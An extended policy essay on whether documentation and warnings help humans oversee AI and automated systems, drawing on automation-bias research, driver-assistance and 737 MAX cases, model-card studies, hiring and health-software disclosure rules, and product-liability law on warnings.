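An overseer needs more than knowledge of where a system fails. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: the overseer has the power to intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in a fit state to act, and wants to do the job properly. Upfront disclosure contributes directly only to the overseer's knowledge. A radiologist could know the manual for her nodule-detection software thoroughly and still miss a cancer because she is tired, because the software's errors are so rare that she no longer expects them, or because her department allows her two minutes per scan.

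### Attention and rare errors

People are bad at watching for something that seldom happens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and respond whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that. They knew exactly what to look for, so a better description of it could hardly have helped. Mackworth later found that the decline largely disappeared when he told observers straight away whether they had caught each signal. Someone supervising an AI rarely gets such immediate feedback, because nobody knows yet which outputs are wrong.

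Watching the dial is more like supervising a car that steers itself than actively reading scans, but radiologists have a related problem. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known cancers into radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers. The clinic and the session differed in other ways, but people searching for objects in simulated luggage in the laboratory also miss more when those objects are rare. People who expect to find nothing seem to need more evidence before they report something.

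If this carries over to an AI's errors, making the software more accurate also makes its remaining errors harder to catch. Telling a radiologist that the software is right 98% of the time wouldn't help, and the radiologist could reasonably become less watchful. Specific disclosure might do better. If the software errs on 2% of all scans but on 10% of blurred ones, a radiologist who knows this can concentrate on the blurred scans, where errors are five times as common as they are overall.

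### Time, skill and authority

Checking also takes time. Faas and colleagues gave four groups of three people, from psychology and computer science, 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline grades or on areas where they thought the AI was weak. Some also liked to pick answers they enjoyed grading, which probably isn't a good way to find errors. The researchers studied how people experienced the work, so their results don't show which approach catches the most wrong grades.

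Suppose the nodule software makes one error in every 500 scans, and a slow second reading takes three minutes and always catches it. Rereading every scan would take 25 hours per error caught. If the manual identifies the tenth of scans that contains half the errors, rereading only those would take five hours per error caught. Disclosure makes checking five times as efficient, but the hospital still needs five hours of reading time for each error it catches, and it misses the other half of the errors.

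An overseer with enough time may still be unable to judge the output. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) cites a study of London police using live facial recognition. Officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Telling them the true rate wouldn't have shown them which of two similar faces was the right one. More detail can even hurt, as in an experiment Green also cites, where people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its mistakes.

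Overseers do better when they have something to check the output against. Green acknowledges an important counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many erroneous scores from a tool that predicts risk to children. These workers also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. A radiologist has the scan itself, so she is fairly well placed to find a nodule the software missed. Someone who sees only an applicant's credit score has little to check it against.

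Finally, employers decide what overseers are rewarded for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of automation bias. Those who expected to justify other things, such as their response times, didn't show the same reduction. A hospital that measures its radiologists mainly on scans per hour should expect them to check less, regardless of what the manual recommends.

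In 2023 the news site STAT reported that managers at a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that staff who strayed from the target risked discipline. The company said the tool was a guide and did not decide coverage. If STAT's account is right, employees there could have known when the algorithm was wrong and still had good reason to follow it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call such arrangements an illusion of control, because they give people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to prevent it.

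Information can help a little even here. A radiologist who wants more time for blurred scans can show her manager the page where the company says they need it, though this only helps if the manager is willing to listen.

### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Many of these obstacles depend on how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organises the work, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act does too little about either. They list causes of automation bias from the psychological literature, including tiredness, workload, task complexity, training and interface design. The nodule software's maker controls the interface and the instructions, while the hospital controls the radiologist's caseload, hours and training. Yet the duty to enable awareness falls only on the provider, and Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as merely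 a duty to notify.

The European Parliament had asked for more in an earlier opinion, which referred to experiments on how people work with automation and called for safety by design as well as training to overcome automation bias. The preamble of the final Act does not include that explanation.

The requirement will also be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision doesn't prove the person who made it was biased. An investigator would normally need many decisions and a way to know which were wrong. This may be possible for missed cancers, but in hiring, for example, people disagree about what a fair shortlist looks like. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony about working conditions is the most practical evidence. An expert could use the time stamps on a radiologist's decisions, for instance, to check whether she spent long enough on each scan.

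They also point out that a provider might satisfy the rule with software that constantly warns that its marks may be wrong. The hospital and its patients would then suffer the consequences when the radiologist dismissed correct marks.

Article 14 also demands that oversight be effective, so Laux and Ruschemeier read it as requiring measures that actually make the bias less likely. They think Article 26 can extend a similar duty to deployers, since it requires competent and properly supported overseers. Their reading is plausible, but no court can apply it to a high-risk system until those duties take effect.

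There is a reasonable case for requiring only awareness of automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier supply much of it themselves. Researchers haven't settled what causes or reduces automation bias in people who oversee AI. They know even less about how it interacts with algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. The Act covers medical devices, exam grading and asylum decisions, and any single remedy would probably be wrong for some of them. A duty to inform people is cheap, and technical standards, which are easier to change than legislation, can add detail later. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies. Testing each oversight arrangement for bias would be best, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies want to impose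 that cost.

This is a good defence of awareness as a minimum, but it depends heavily on the standards. Lawmakers have already delayed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards weren't ready, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that industry may capture the process of writing them. If the standards are vague, many providers will probably do little more than add a paragraph to the manual.

### Green's argument that oversight rules make things worse

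Green objects to the oversight rules themselves, and his objection applies even when a provider informs the overseer well. He examined 41 laws, bills and policy documents on the use of algorithms by governments. Some restrict only decisions that an algorithm makes alone, so a government can avoid the restriction by having a person approve everything the algorithm decides. Others protect the official's discretion to disagree with the algorithm. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green finds that most of the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect.

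Green then argues that an ineffective safeguard is worse than an obvious gap. Suppose a city wants to use an algorithm that critics consider inaccurate. The law allows it on condition that an official makes the final decision. The official can't reliably spot the errors, so most remain, but the critics have lost their strongest objection. Without the oversight rule, the city might have had to improve the algorithm or give it up. He adds that front-line staff then tend to take the blame, even though they have little control over the system.

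Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court required the scores to come with a written warning that listed concerns about the tool, and it said that a score could inform a sentence but not determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green thinks this guidance is contradictory, because it tells judges that the tool is accurate enough to improve their decisions but also that it may be wrong or biased. There is also no reason to use a score if it may only accompany a sentence that the judge would have passed anyway.

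Green would instead make an agency justify the algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which, unlike the public, can test its staff.

His claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is less certain than his claim that people oversee algorithms badly. He supports the first claim with examples but doesn't compare places that have such rules with places that don't. Without weak oversight, some places might use the same algorithm with no human involved. The staff in Allegheny County also show that oversight sometimes works, so it seems better to ask for evidence about each arrangement than to assume they all fail.

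### Drivers who know they should pay attention

Millions of people have received instructions, in manuals and on the dashboard, to supervise driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise.

Many drivers seem to think their driver-assistance systems need less supervision than they do. In a survey of about 600 regular users, published in 2022 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, 53% of General Motors' Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. These people owned the cars and had access to the manuals. The differences may partly reflect who buys each car, but they also suggest that drivers learn more from what a system lets them do, such as taking their hands off the wheel with Super Cruise,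 than from the instruction to stay alert that comes with all three.

The product's name may matter too. In a 2019 survey by the same institute, more than 2,000 drivers saw only the names of five systems. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", while no more than 33% thought so for any other name. In 2020, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety had people try the same car under one of two invented names. People told it had "AutonoDrive" overestimated the system more than those told it had "DriveAssist". But the AutonoDrive briefing also stressed what the system could do, while the DriveAssist briefing stressed its limits, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has raised the same concern about the word "Autopilot", CBT News reports.

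NHTSA had a more serious concern about how the system kept drivers attentive. It had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. Claims Journal's *US Agency Seeks Updated Responses from Tesla in Autopilot Probe* (2023) reports that, in an earlier set of 11 crashes, nine vehicles showed no driver engagement or alerts until the last minute before the collision, and four showed no alerts at all during the final period on Autopilot. So at least some of these drivers had no recent alert to ignore.

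In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads, because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks on the driver's attention. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites preliminary tests of updated cars and 20 crashes that happened after the update. It also notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Without the number of miles driven, the crash count doesn't show whether the update prevented other crashes.

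The recall was a poor test of whether stronger alerts work, because the alerts may not have been much stronger. In May 2024, NHTSA investigators told Tesla they could find no difference between the attention warnings before and after the update, according to Fortune (2024).

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure how many drivers watch the road. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), published in September, covers the recall and two newer Tesla investigations but mentions no outcome of the inquiry.

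The newer investigations concern Full Self-Driving, a more advanced Tesla system that also needs constant supervision. NHTSA (2026) found that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. A driver who relied on the alert would have had almost no time to react. In September 2026, the congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transport secretary about 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas. He also objected to an on-screen message, which Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* quotes as "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." In his view, this encourages people to use the system just when they are least able to supervise it. (The videos show that drivers fall asleep, but not how often.)

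In the best-documented case, a driver using Ford's BlueCruise hit a stationary car at about 75 miles per hour in San Antonio in February 2024, killing the other driver. Ford had written in the manual that drivers must keep their eyes on the road at all times. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the federal accident investigators, found that the Ford had also alerted its driver to look at the road 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The investigators concluded that he was probably looking at the navigation screen and relied too much on the automation. He told Ford that he had been paying attention and did not recall any alerts.

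Ford's design made this kind of distraction easy. The car alerted drivers only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a brief glance at the road reset the timer. So a driver could spend most of a minute looking at a map without triggering an alert. In a second fatal crash eight days later, in Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. The monitoring camera couldn't tell whether a driver was watching the road or a phone held in front of it.

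The manual also gave general warnings about cruise control but left out a significant limit. Above 65 miles per hour, the car's cruise control deliberately doesn't slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors might mistake a bridge or a sign for a stopped car, making the car brake for no reason. A driver who knew about this limit might have watched fast roads more closely, but he would still have needed to look up. The driver ahead of him, who had no cruise control and was watching the road, saw the stationary car and changed lanes in time.

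### Pilots who weren't told

Boeing failed to mention MCAS, an automatic trim system on the 737 MAX, in the pilots' manuals. The system relied on a single sensor and pushed the plane's nose down when that sensor indicated it was too high. In October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The pilots tried to counter a system they had never heard of, and all 189 people on board died.

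Boeing had reason to think that pilots might struggle. Its safety analysis assumed that they would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, but a US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic. A description of MCAS in the manual could have helped the Lion Air crew work out what was wrong sooner. It wasn't necessary for survival, since another crew had met the same fault on the same plane the day before and landed safely after switching off the electric trim, although that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help.

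After the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration told airlines how to respond to the fault, and Boeing disclosed that MCAS existed. In March 2019, MCAS malfunctioned on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew switched off the electric trim, as Boeing had instructed, but the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't move the manual trim wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. American investigators later argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures properly, including controlling their speed. Even if they were right, the crew lost the aircraft despite knowing what to switch off.

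Before the 737 MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, Boeing changed the software so that it compared readings from two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration also required airlines to train pilots on the system in a simulator.

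## Does technical documentation reach the people who supervise AI?

Technical documents about AI mostly reach specialists and buyers, and there is little sign that front-line overseers read them. For a radiologist to learn about a system's weaknesses, the developer of the underlying model has to tell the company that makes the product, the company has to tell the hospital, and the hospital has to tell its staff.

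Suppose the nodule software runs on another firm's general image model, and that firm knows its model does badly on low-resolution images. The software company has to find out how this affects chest CT scans, because the model's developer never tested any. The hospital then has to find out which of its scanners produce low-resolution images. Each organisation has to add something the previous one couldn't know, so forwarding the original document wouldn't be enough.

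### What the documents contain

The usual document at the first handover is a model card, a format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card lists the model's developer, version, intended uses and uses to avoid. It describes the training and test data, reports results for different groups or conditions, and ends with ethical concerns and caveats.

Instructions for use come with the finished product and contain much of the same information as the model's technical documentation, but for one particular job. The two documents can differ and both be correct, because a model that is accurate on everyday photographs may be poor at reading scans.

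Few of these documents are written mainly for front-line users. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) includes one that is, a one-page label for a model at Duke University Hospital that estimates an adult patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The table compares the label with what a clinician who receives an alert would need to know.

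| What the clinician needs to know | Is it on the label? |
|---|---|
| Which patients the model isn't meant for | Yes: patients in intensive care, and those who have already had sepsis during this stay |
| What to do after an alert | Yes: assess the patient further, and don't treat the score as a diagnosis |
| How many alerts are false | Yes, but as a statistic that many readers would have to work out |
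| Why the model flagged this patient | No: the label warns that the model gives no reasons |
| Which eligible patients it tends to miss | No |

The last row matters most for catching errors. Even a clinician who has memorized the label can't tell which patients without an alert deserve a second look. The article also doesn't test whether the label changed anyone's decisions. Even so, the label is far more useful at the bedside than most model cards.

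### How complete the documents are

Many model cards leave out the information on limitations and evaluation that a supervisor would want. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most cards described how the model was trained, but fewer than one in five had anything under limitations or under evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for some popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards, which suggests that people choosing a model look at the card. The cards in the study are several years old, and many came from hobbyists and students, so they are a poor guide to what large companies publish now.

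The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers of general-purpose models out of 100 on what they disclose. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell to 40 from 58 a year earlier. Stanford University (2025) groups the 13 companies into three clusters, scoring around 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens after release.

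Part of the fall in scores may come from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to update the original indicators, and the index also scored some companies for the first time. But Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, which seems like a large drop for new indicators alone to explain.

Two other results suggest that companies disclose more when someone who matters to them asks. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) found that developers prepared reports for the researchers and published new information on an average of 16 indicators each. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that in 2025, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers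 may well demand such information, though four companies are too few to be sure.

A high score wouldn't necessarily help the radiologist. The index measures public disclosure on subjects such as training data and economic impact, but she needs to know about blurred scans. A company could also score badly while privately giving its paying customers good documents.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

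New York City has tried to make documentation compulsory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish a summary and notify applicants.

Few employers seem to have published anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for the documents of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). The researchers couldn't say how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the tool's output outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can therefore decide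 that it doesn't need to audit the tool or publish anything, even though those recruiters would have benefited from an audit when overseeing the tool.

In nearly all the published audits, the tools also met a common rule of thumb for discrimination, that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published their audits.

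The New York State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, found that the city was hardly enforcing the law. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two. The low number isn't surprising, since applicants who never get a notice are unlikely to know that a tool was used.

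### The American rule for health software

The largest experiment in documentation for people at work is about to end. The federal rule HTI-1 has required makers of certified health-record software to document the predictive tools they supply with it, such as sepsis alerts. Compliance began on 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. The rule had a wide reach because certified software supports more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

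Users had to be able to see 31 "source attributes" for each tool, often called an AI model card. They included who built the tool and who paid for it, the patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data and how well it performed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal. Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools.

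In December 2025, the federal health-technology office, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to abolish both duties. Its successor, ONC, finalised the change in October 2026, and the duties end on 28 December 2026.

The office mainly argued that nobody used the documents. Software developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to read them. ASTP/ONC (2025) added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one, or that a hospital had dropped a bad algorithm because of one. The office had once predicted that better choices of sepsis tools alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now said the rule's benefits weren't appearing. It also argued that the rule treated competitors unequally, because it bound makers of certified software but not the many other companies that sell similar AI. Developers also said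 the duties were costly and held back innovation.

Opponents mostly replied that the office was considering the wrong readers. *Nonalgorithmic* reports that a large majority of commenters on the proposal wanted to keep the documents, and some said the real readers were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. There is some support for this. *ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to hospital AI governance, makes the 31 attributes a required item on the checklist for new clinical AI tools. The rural hospitals' association NRHA had supported HTI-1 partly because it made algorithms more transparent, and said its members had invested heavily to comply with the rule as a whole.

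The office is probably right about clinicians at the bedside, but it has little evidence about everyone else. It cited no test of whether staff used the documents, and "no public evidence" is a weak argument when nobody has published a count of their use. Such counts are possible, because in the same proposal ASTP/ONC used developers' figures to show that clinicians relied on a different feature. Customers of one company, Epic, reconciled 66 million medications. The developers' letter about clinicians' lack of time dates from April 2025, less than four months after compliance began, and it came from companies that had to pay for the documents. A hospital that replaces its sepsis tool every few years would hardly have had time by then to use the documents to choose a new one.

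The rule's defenders had no measurements either. A checklist shows that someone thinks hospitals should ask for the documents, but not that a committee ever rejected a tool because of them. The original rule would have been much better if it had required developers to report how often anyone opened the documents.

The argument about unequal treatment is stronger. A hospital can't compare two sepsis tools if only one comes with the 31 attributes, and restaurant grades were useful because people could compare them. The office said it lacked the legal authority to cover everyone, so it had to choose between an uneven rule and no rule.

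HHS did soften other parts of its proposal. It had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), but the final rule removed 14. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software developers, welcomed several of the adjustments. Officials expect the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, but that figure doesn't show how much of the saving comes from dropping the model cards.

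### From a published document to a changed decision

Even a complete, compulsory document may change nothing. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons for this in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They discuss laws that require developers to describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013, but the reasons also apply to other documents.

The first is a specification gap, in which the law requires information that can't achieve the law's aim. For example, a writer may want to know whether a company trained a model on her book. AB 2013 requires the company to say whether its data include copyrighted material, which doesn't answer her question. She would need a way to look up a particular work, and no current law requires one. Similarly, an auditor can't tell from a summary whether data represent the population, and needs a large random sample or the whole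 dataset. Even that might not show whether the model is fair, because a developer can correct for skewed data during training.

The second is an enforcement gap. Shen and colleagues show how poorly American authorities have policed the nutrition label, a favourite model for AI disclosure. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Enforcement of AB 2013 looks weaker still. The law gives no agency the job of enforcing it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. An honest disclosure that leads to a copyright suit may cost a company far more, so some companies may sensibly prefer to risk the fine.

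The third, the impact gap, is between publishing information and changing what companies do or what the public understands. Even an accurate and complete disclosure can fail to change either.

The nodule software's manual could fail in all three ways. It might give only overall accuracy when the radiologist needs to know how accurate the software is on blurred scans. It might mention blur but understate the problem, and nobody might check the claim. Or it might be accurate, but the radiologist might not have time to read blurred scans more slowly. A more detailed manual would help only with the first problem.

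### Developers' terms

Contracts weaken the first step in passing on information, from the developer to its customers. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of five developers of general-purpose AI (OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection). All five supplied their services "as is", meaning the customer accepts any faults, including hidden ones. They also disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability and accuracy, and excluded most types of damages. At least four capped their liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. Anthropic's terms went furthest, requiring businesses that used its models to cover it against essentially any claim related to that use, even if the businesses had complied with the terms.

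The software company in the example has to tell hospitals how accurate its product is, but this depends partly on a model whose developer promises nothing about accuracy. The company can and should test the finished product. But it can't inspect the training data, and if the developer changes the model, the old test results may no longer hold. A small company also has little power to negotiate better terms.

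The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, published the comparison while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. It wanted to rebut the idea that lawmakers could regulate only the final product and let customers demand good information from their suppliers. But "as is" clauses are common in software contracts, and a developer can disclaim a warranty and still publish useful test results. The terms date from 2023, and some have changed. From January 2024, for instance, Anthropic agreed to defend commercial customers against copyright claims, though this doesn't help a customer who gets a wrong answer.

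The final AI Act partly adopted the institute's view. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, with an exception for many open-source models. The software company therefore has a right to information it can use in its own tests, but not to a warranty.

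### The case for documents that few users read

Technical documentation can be useful even if no overseer reads it, because a purchasing committee can use it to choose a better product. Specialists can also handle 31 attributes, far too many for a radiologist between scans, so it makes little sense to judge documents meant for specialists by how many clinicians read them.

Documents also record what a company claimed at a particular time. If a company promises in its manual that its software finds 90% of nodules, and the hospital's records show that it finds 80%, the hospital can demand an explanation. Without the manual, the hospital would have only its staff's memory of a sales presentation. Courts can also use the manual as evidence of what each side knew.

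Regulators and auditors are less certain to read technical documentation. New York City barely checked its employers, which supports the doubts of Guha and colleagues about agencies' capacity. But checks can be very informative. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the pilot's first three months, the Medicare agency sent compliance demands to four of the six companies involved. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' reviews raised the figure to 84%, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. Nobody could have predicted that result from a manual. It came from recording what the system and its overseers did, and the public learned of it only through a lawsuit over access to the records.

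After 28 December, American hospitals can still use their purchase contracts to ask for the 31 attributes, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on getting them, but a small rural hospital may lack both the bargaining power to get the documents and the staff to read them.

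## What does a warning do to a maker's legal liability?

A warning protects a company fairly well against claims that it failed to warn people, but poorly against claims that it could have made the product safer. American and European law broadly agree here. They differ more over who has to prove what, and over whether a mistake by someone like the radiologist reduces what the company must pay.

### Design and warnings in American law

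In the United States, judges in each state have developed much of the law on defective products case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises this kind of law in books called Restatements, and state courts choose whether to follow them. The current one on products is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). (A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue.)

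Under section 2, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable danger, and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. The test for failure to warn is the same, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design.

Most courts decide design cases by weighing a product's risks against its usefulness, according to *Restatement Third, Torts*, an article on the 1998 rules, though requiring the injured person to show a safer alternative is controversial. If the maker of the nodule software could add an automatic blur check for $200,000 that would prevent five missed cancers a year, a jury would very likely call the change reasonable. It might not if the check also rejected a third of the usable scans. The jury can also weigh the warning in the manual, the cost of the change, and what the company's marketing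 led people to expect.

But a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. The Institute's official comment on section 2 explains that a warning may not reach users, or they may be inattentive or have little motivation to follow it, which fits the evidence on how people use warnings. In the Institute's example, a worker slips while jumping onto the back step of a moving garbage truck and loses a foot in the compactor. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away, but no sign could have stopped him from slipping. A guard might still have protected his foot when he slipped.

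Courts haven't always taken this view. Under a comment in the previous Restatement, from 1965, a seller could assume that people would read and follow a warning, and a product that was safe for those who did so was not defective. *The Heeding Presumption In South Carolina* (Nichols, 2019) describes a case where a portable grain auger tipped up and killed the man operating it. The maker had told users to support one end or anchor the other, and he had done neither. A South Carolina court held that an adequate warning could make up for a dangerous design, though it wasn't sure this warning was adequate. It declined to consider whether the company could have built a safer auger. The state's highest court adopted the newer approach to design in 2010. Any court that still follows the old comment may let a warning excuse a design flaw. *Remove Child Before Washing* describes an obvious conflict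 between that comment and the newer approach.

### A clear label that the user ignored

The Texas Supreme Court had to choose between the two comments in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, and leaning over it as he inflated it, when the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned users never to do either of these things and showed an explosion throwing a worker into the air.

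His lawyers argued that Goodrich should have used a stronger bead, the ring of steel wire that holds a tyre to its rim. They didn't claim that the label was inadequate. Competitors had used the stronger bead since the early 1980s, and Goodrich adopted it for other tyres a year after making this one. The jury put all of the responsibility on Goodrich and awarded $5.5 million in compensation.

The Texas Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the finding of a design defect. The dissenters thought the label had made the tyre reasonably safe, and they had some evidence that it worked. According to Goodrich, 33 of the 34 other lawsuits over such explosions involved tyres without the picture. This isn't conclusive, because older tyres may have had more time to cause accidents. The majority agreed that the accident record was relevant but left the jury to decide how much it counted.

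Goodrich also argued that Martinez must have been careless because he did not follow a warning in plain sight. Under comparative fault rules, an injured person's own carelessness reduces the damages he receives. If a jury sets damages at $500,000 and finds him 30% at fault, he receives $350,000. In some states he receives nothing if he is more than half at fault.

The court held that ignoring a warning doesn't automatically prove carelessness. Martinez had just taken a 16-inch tyre off the wheel, so he assumed the wheel was 16 inches too. A colleague testified that the shop's tyre-changing machine was broken and that he had repeatedly asked for repairs. There was no evidence that the shop had the safety cage or extension hose that the label called for. An overseer whose employer leaves her no time to check an AI's outputs could make a similar argument.

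### Would a better warning have changed anything?

Someone who sues over a missing warning has to show that a proper one would have prevented the injury. Nichols calls this a matter of psychology, whereas an engineer can test whether a stronger part would have held. Often the best evidence is the injured person's own claim that they would have been more careful, which is unavailable if they have died.

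Many states therefore presume that the person would have read and followed an adequate warning. *Defeating heeding presumption* calls this the majority rule. A company can rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the user was drunk or couldn't read. Winston & Strawn's *The heeding presumption's evolving role in pharma suits* describes a case that a patient lost after a doctor testified that fuller warnings would not have changed his choice of implant and that he relied more on the medical literature.

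The presumption is hard to reconcile with the evidence on how often people read warnings. Nevada's Supreme Court rejected it partly for that reason in *Rivera v. Philip Morris, Inc* (Saitta, 2009), a case about a smoker's death. The court quoted an earlier Montana decision that warnings "often go unread or, where read, ignored". It also worried that the presumption would encourage companies to rely on warnings instead of making safe products.

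In *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, Geistfeld (1997) makes the better argument for the presumption, which is about incentives. Suppose that a missing warning would have prevented 20 of 100 injuries, but only five of those 20 people can prove it. Without the presumption, the company pays for only five injuries and has too little reason to write the warning. With it, the company may also pay for many of the 80 injuries that no warning would have prevented. As a compromise, Nichols proposes applying the presumption only when the injured person can't testify. That seems sensible, but it doesn't help living claimants whom a jury disbelieves. The full presumption also gives companies another reason to pile up warnings, since they could lose a case over any warning they leave out.

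### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices have to warn the doctor but not the patient. In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*, Groban (2024) explained for the California Supreme Court that a doctor can understand technical risks and weigh them for a particular patient, which most patients can't do for themselves. A company that properly warns the doctor has done its duty, so if the doctor doesn't tell the patient, the patient can sue the doctor but not the company. The company also doesn't have to warn doctors about risks the medical profession already knows.

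Michelle Himes had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for severe depression that uses an electric current to cause a seizure. She sued the device's maker over permanent memory loss and brain damage, risks she said it had not disclosed to her doctor. The doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway. The court held that Himes could still win if she showed that he would have passed a stronger warning on to her, and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment despite his advice. A maker can therefore be liable for failing to give a warning that wouldn't have changed the doctor's recommendation.

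The company's lawyer also said that the doctor had never read anything the company sent him. The court did not decide whether this would defeat the claim against the company. The answer could matter a lot for AI, because if it would, a company that left a weakness out of its manual might defend itself by arguing that users don't read manuals.

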